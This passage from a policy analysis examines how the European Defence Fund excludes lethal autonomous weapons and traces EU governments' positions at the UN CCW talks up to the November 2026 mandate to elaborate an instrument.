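The Commission must reject proposals that it considers ethically unacceptable. This is firmer than the wording the Council was revising in October 2018, under which such projects "may be rejected". The ethics review can therefore stop a project that Article 10(6) would allow, such as the general-purpose targeting software, but only if the Commission and its experts object.

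They may not object often. *The European Defence Fund* (Brunet, 2024), a report by the Barcelona peace research institute Centre Delàs in collaboration with ENAAT, quotes the same guidelines as accepting a human "in the loop", "on the loop" or "in command". A human in the loop approves each attack, while a human on the loop only supervises and can intervene. A human in command may be even further removed. An applicant can therefore follow the guidelines without promising that a person will make the decision to fire.

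Brunet calls the self-assessments "a box-ticking exercise" and criticises the Commission's secrecy. In May 2024, ENAAT asked for all documents on the legal and ethical review of 101 projects. The Commission identified four general documents, one of which was already public, and refused to release the other three, saying this would seriously undermine its decision-making. After ENAAT appealed, the Commission's Secretariat-General ordered their release in August. According to Brunet, the two guidance notes on humanitarian law and the description of the Fund's methodology contained little more than lists of treaties and references.

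The Commission had defended its procedure in April 2024, before the report appeared, in reply to a question that Özlem Demirel, a member of The Left, had submitted ten months earlier. Demirel asked whether the Commission had ever found a project ethically unacceptable. The Commission replied that it had not rejected any proposal with a conditional ethics clearance, because the applicants had all made the changes it wanted. It did not say whether any proposal had failed to get even a conditional clearance. It declined to name the experts, citing the regulation, and said that it ensured compliance with international law, including the duty to review the legality of new weapons.

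The lack of rejections could mean that the review corrects problems in time or that it is lenient, and outsiders cannot tell which without seeing the assessments. Brunet is right that this secrecy is a weakness, but the report does not show that the Fund has paid for a forbidden weapon. Brunet examined six projects that together received €396.7 million, about a third of the money awarded in the 2021 round. One developed medical countermeasures, and another high-altitude balloons and airships for surveillance. On a project for fighter cockpits, the Commission said that pilots would always supervise the unmanned aircraft under their responsibility, which is reassuring only if supervising means more than watching.

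As of April 2024, Santopinto had likewise found no indication that EU money had financed autonomous lethal technology. Santopinto attributes this more to the Commission's caution than to the law, and warns that the Commission could change its mind as international competition increases.

Turek suggests inviting the Fund's officials to the international talks to explain how they apply the test of meaningful human control. This would be useful because the Commission has had to apply a term that states have debated for years without defining. Turek also compares the regulation to the two-tier approach, since it excludes some projects and sets ethical requirements for the rest. The resemblance is loose because the Fund's requirements apply to a project's development and, unlike the ICRC's second tier, do not limit how an army uses the weapon.

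### What the exclusion leaves free

The exclusion does not apply to national weapons programmes. Governments also cooperate through the European Defence Agency, which answers to the Council. In 2023 the agency began a project on highly autonomous armed ground vehicles. Santopinto reports that it promises to keep a human in the loop.

The exclusion also does little to control what happens after a project ends. The companies own the results, and under Articles 20 and 23 of the EU regulation, member states remain free to decide their own policy on arms exports. A company could finish a supervised drone with EU support, add an unsupervised mode at its own expense and sell it abroad if its government agreed. The AI Act would not prevent this because it excludes systems for exclusively military use, as Finabel (2026) explains in a paper on the Act's security exception.

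An amendment of 19 December 2025 left Article 10(6) unchanged but opened the Fund to Ukraine, so Ukrainian companies can now join projects on the same terms as EU companies. Some of them have wartime experience with drones that find and attack targets by themselves, so their participation may force the Commission to decide borderline cases it has so far been able to avoid.

According to Santopinto, lawmakers included similar wording in two laws of 2023, EDIRPA, which subsidises joint arms purchases, and ASAP, which supports ammunition production. The exclusion therefore applies to making and buying weapons as well as developing them, but still only with EU money. In 2024, Santopinto thought the next programme, the European Defence Industry Programme (EDIP), would probably include it too.

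The Fund's exclusion is temporary because the regulation covers spending only until 31 December 2027. The exclusion will not automatically apply to defence spending under the EU budget for 2028–2034. To keep it, Parliament and the Council would have to write a similar exclusion into the new law, and they could make it stricter or weaker.

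## EU governments at the Geneva talks, 2017 to 2026

When the CCW's expert group first met in November 2017, France and Germany jointly proposed a political declaration in which states would affirm that humans should make the ultimate decisions on lethal force and keep sufficient control over their weapons. A code of conduct could follow, and a committee of technical experts would keep governments informed about new developments.

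Austria took the opposite position within months. According to *Crunch Time* (2019), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, 26 states were calling for a ban after the group's meeting in April 2018. Austria was one of four newcomers and the only EU member among the 26. In August, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. Parliament called for the same mandate in September, siding with Austria against the EU's two largest member states.

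Germany's position was ambiguous. In the 2018 coalition agreement, the governing parties promised to work for the worldwide *Ächtung* of autonomous weapons beyond human control. *Ächtung* can mean either outlawing something or merely condemning it, and a declaration would achieve only the second.

### France's case against a ban

Florence Parly, then France's armed forces minister, said in April 2019 that France refused to leave decisions of life and death to machines that kill without any human control. In April 2021 the ministry's Defence Ethics Committee made this position more precise. It rejected "fully autonomous" lethal weapons, which could change their own rules of operation and engage targets without any assessment by military command. But it accepted "partially autonomous" ones, to which a commander may delegate even the identification and engagement of targets, within limits the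 commander has set.

The first category is close to the definition in the EPP's motion of 2018 and covers almost as few weapons. Supporters of a treaty want rules for weapons that armies have or are likely to buy, and nearly all of these belong to France's second category.

France answered that command makes such weapons acceptable, because an officer decides on the mission, sets its limits and is responsible for the result. Treaty supporters reply that an officer who has approved a target type and an area still does not know what the weapon will strike. Artillery crews often do not know this either, because they rarely see where their shells land, but they do choose the point of impact. How convincing the French answer is depends on how tight the limits are, and France wanted each state to set its own.

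France also relied on existing humanitarian law, which requires parties to the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions to review the legality of new weapons. But each state conducts its own reviews, usually in secret, and two states can reach opposite conclusions about the same munition. Austria made this objection in September 2026, when it warned of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", according to the United Nations' automatic transcript. A treaty would give all reviewers the same standard, though it would not end such differences.

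The last French argument was that a ban without the United States, Russia and China would restrain only the armies least likely to misuse the weapons. Human Rights Watch (2021) nevertheless urged governments to consider negotiating outside the CCW. The usual precedent is the 1997 mine ban treaty, which led most of the world to give up a common weapon even though those three countries never joined.

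The mine treaty became a weaker precedent in 2025, when Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave it because they feared Russia, which was not bound by it. France's doubt was therefore reasonable, but it concerns how long a treaty would last under threat, not whether the weapons are acceptable. It also applies less to a protocol that the major powers have helped to write, which is one reason Austria kept working within the CCW.

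### What France and Germany accepted in 2022

Belgium chaired the expert group in 2021. That December, the CCW's Sixth Review Conference could have begun treaty negotiations but instead extended the group's discussions, with ten days of meetings in 2022. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "ambiguous".

France and Germany changed their position in 2022 more than the talks themselves changed. In July, they submitted a working paper with Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden that adopted the two-tier approach. States would outlaw lethal autonomous weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate other weapons with autonomous functions to ensure appropriate human control, accountability and measures against foreseeable risks. UNIDIR's *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous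 Weapons* (2023), a survey by the UN's disarmament research institute, lists the paper beside rival proposals that included a draft sixth protocol.

The paper went beyond the 2017 declaration by including a prohibition, but only on weapons that France had already renounced. It did not adopt the ICRC's proposal to forbid autonomous weapons that target people, so a drone that hunted soldiers within a commander's limits would have been regulated rather than banned. France and Germany had agreed on the structure of possible rules, but they did not commit themselves to a treaty and left open whether the rules would be legally binding.

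Other EU members still held a different position. In 2022, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Luxembourg and Malta signed a separate paper with a larger group of mostly non-European states.

### A joint line without a treaty

In 2018 Parliament asked EU governments for a common position, but they never agreed on the one it wanted. In April 2024 Santopinto judged that several of them had no intention of changing their positions. By then the Council had not even adopted a definition of lethal autonomous weapons.

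The governments did agree on statements for the EU to make in Geneva and New York, which show how far their agreement went. European Union (2025), a working paper that Norway, Ukraine and six other countries joined, deals with autonomous weapons in one of its ten paragraphs. It states that humans must retain "context-appropriate" judgement and control, and remain accountable for decisions on the use of force. It also restates the EU's support for the two-tier approach and states an expectation that the CCW will "deliver concrete results by the end of 2026". It does not specify those results or call for a ban or a treaty.

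The European Union was even more cautious in a statement to the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. It said that the two-tier approach "offers a path" towards the "possible prohibition and regulation" of these weapons. Because of the word "possible", governments that wanted a protocol and those that wanted guidelines could both support the sentence.

The two-tier approach was some progress, since it would include new prohibitions, whereas Mogherini's 2018 answer to Parliament had relied on existing law and human responsibility. But EU diplomats could not use the joint position to demand negotiations, so governments that wanted negotiations had to organise in smaller groups.

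EU governments were divided in late 2025 over joining a group of states that considered the chair's draft good enough to begin negotiating an instrument. Brazil presented this position to the expert group in September on behalf of 42 countries. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that a working paper repeated it in November for 44 states. The 44 included fifteen EU members: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, Portugal, Slovenia, Spain and Sweden.

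Eight years after proposing a declaration, France and Germany were on the same list as Austria. The twelve absentees were Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Greece, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania and Slovakia. Absence does not prove opposition, since the Netherlands chaired the talks and had reason to stay neutral, and Malta had signed the 2022 paper with Austria. But the absentees also include Poland, Romania and all three Baltic states, which have the most reason to fear a Russian attack.

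### The votes in New York

Austria also took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can adopt a resolution over Russia's objection. The Assembly adopted the first resolution in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. It adopted a second in 2024 by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, and a third in 2025 by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United States voted for the first two and against the third.

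On 29 October 2026, the First Committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

No EU government voted against any of the four resolutions, and at most nine abstained in 2026. But the votes understate the division within the Union. "An instrument" can be a treaty or a set of guidelines, so a government could vote yes without having decided which it wanted. The resolutions are also not binding, so a yes vote did not commit a government to join any instrument the Geneva talks produced.

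### What the expert group agreed in September 2026

The expert group had worked since 2024 on "a set of elements of an instrument", a task that left the instrument's legal nature open. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told Reuters in March 2026 that states would be "overtaken by technological developments" if they waited, ThePrint reported. On 4 September, after thirty days of formal meetings over three years, the group adopted its report by consensus.

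The agreed elements characterize the weapons, affirm that humanitarian law applies, and require control and human judgement to ensure compliance with it. They also list measures to reduce risks and preserve accountability. France told the preparatory meeting the following week that the report confirmed the two-tier approach. Cuba complained that the approach was missing. According to the United Nations' transcript, Brazil said that earlier drafts had contained clear prohibitions and that the final text had "diluted" them, which helps to explain the disagreement.

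The negotiators had also removed requirements that weapons be reliable and predictable and that their actions be traceable. Ireland regretted the loss of these requirements, as well as of legal reviews for modified weapons and any role for ethical perspectives. Austria said that "a few delegations" had demanded many of the changes at the last minute. It did not name them, but Løvold writes that American and Russian representatives deleted or weakened widely supported provisions.

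Some of the losses affected France directly. Its delegate listed limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters among the matters still to be settled. France has always said that the main thing it would not build is a weapon that changes its own mission, and the group had been unable to agree even on restricting such weapons.

EU governments disagreed about the next step. Ireland and Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol, and Austria said further deliberation would settle nothing. Italy spoke of "the negotiation of a future instrument", while Spain asked for the best possible mandate. France said the mandate "could be" for negotiations, but France would work with others on any version that could win consensus. Germany looked forward to "advancing and deepening our collective work on a meaningful instrument".

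Belgium was in both camps. It had written a paper on the options with France, Germany and Singapore, and one of those options was to continue the existing discussions. Ireland welcomed the paper but ruled out that option. At the meeting, Singapore repeated France's earlier doubt, saying that a binding instrument would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable weapons did not join.

### From one year to two

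In October, Belgium sided with Austria, and together with Ireland, Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama they formally proposed negotiations on a new protocol. The proposal called for 25 days of talks in three sessions, with a draft ready for the CCW's annual meeting in 2027. Løvold reports that it contained no specific prohibitions and would have built on the elements agreed in September. The sponsors were asking other governments to accept a binding protocol and a deadline before they knew most of the protocol's content.

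On 23 October, Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee at the Review Conference, offered a slower timetable as a concession but kept the goal of a protocol. The new timetable provided for fifteen days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end.

Britain, France and Germany supported negotiations without first deciding whether the result would be legally binding. This approach might have brought in Russia and the United States, which rejected binding rules, but it would also have left the central question open until the end of the talks, when any party could still block a binding result.

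### Russia and the EU's right to speak

Just before the Review Conference, Russia began a dispute over whether the EU should be heard. The EU has attended CCW meetings as an observer since 1995, and in recent years it has often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. The joint paper of November 2025 devoted more space to condemning the invasion than to discussing autonomous weapons.

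On 12 and 13 November 2026, Russia refused to approve the agendas of two annual meetings on older protocols unless observers spoke only at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner". It also insisted that the whole observer segment stop if any state complained of a breach. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Ireland, which held the Council's presidency, called this "a prospective veto". Germany and other EU members objected that it would let one delegation take over the conference president's powers. The United States and Britain also criticised the Russian conditions. Both meetings ended without an agenda.

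The dispute continued when the Review Conference opened on 16 November, and Russia's objections forced the cancellation of some formal sessions. Russia's conditions would have restricted when the EU, the ICRC and civil society groups could speak. The 27 EU governments would have kept their own right to speak, so the direct effect on their influence would have been small. The lost time was a bigger problem, because the conference had five days to agree on a mandate.

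### The mandate of 21 November

Schialer's proposal had the support of a clear majority early in the week. By Thursday evening, the text included alternatives to its main provisions, such as "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate". According to Løvold, the text then changed from a "framework protocol" to a protocol, then to an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and finally to an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.

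At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft was a mandate to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" and no longer promised a treaty. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and both were removed within an hour and a half. The conference decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that the new rules are due within two years and that their legal force is undecided.

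The earlier mandates help show how much this mattered. They are quoted by Bruun in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, by United Nations (2022) and by Automated Decision Research.

| Decision | What the expert group was to do | With what |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | "explore and agree on" | "possible recommendations on options" |
| 2021 | "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus" | "possible measures" |
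| 2023 | "consider and formulate, by consensus" | "a set of elements of an instrument" |
| 2026 | "elaborate, by consensus" | "an instrument" |

The 2026 mandate uses the same verb as the 2021 mandate, which produced no treaty, but the group must now write an instrument and not just measures or elements for one. The wording still allows a protocol, but it also allows a declaration of the kind that France and Germany proposed in 2017. A diplomat from a country that supports new laws told Reuters that the result "could have been much worse".

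This result partly resembles what cautious EU governments had been willing to accept. France and Germany had resisted a commitment to a treaty since 2017, and in 2026 they were still prepared to leave the legal status open. Austria, Belgium and Ireland were not, but there was no common EU demand for a protocol because the other EU governments never united behind them.

By late 2025, France and Germany both supported negotiations, and the EU as a whole had endorsed prohibitions and regulations as the way forward. Russia had both words and the prohibitions removed from the mandate, against the wishes of even the more hesitant European governments. The United States also opposed binding rules, although accounts of the last night attribute the final objections to Russia.

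A united EU could not have overridden either country within the CCW. Unity might have mattered more earlier, when the United States was still voting for the General Assembly's resolutions, or if all 27 member states had been ready to negotiate a treaty outside the CCW. France's doubts about a ban without the major powers made a threat to negotiate elsewhere hard to believe.
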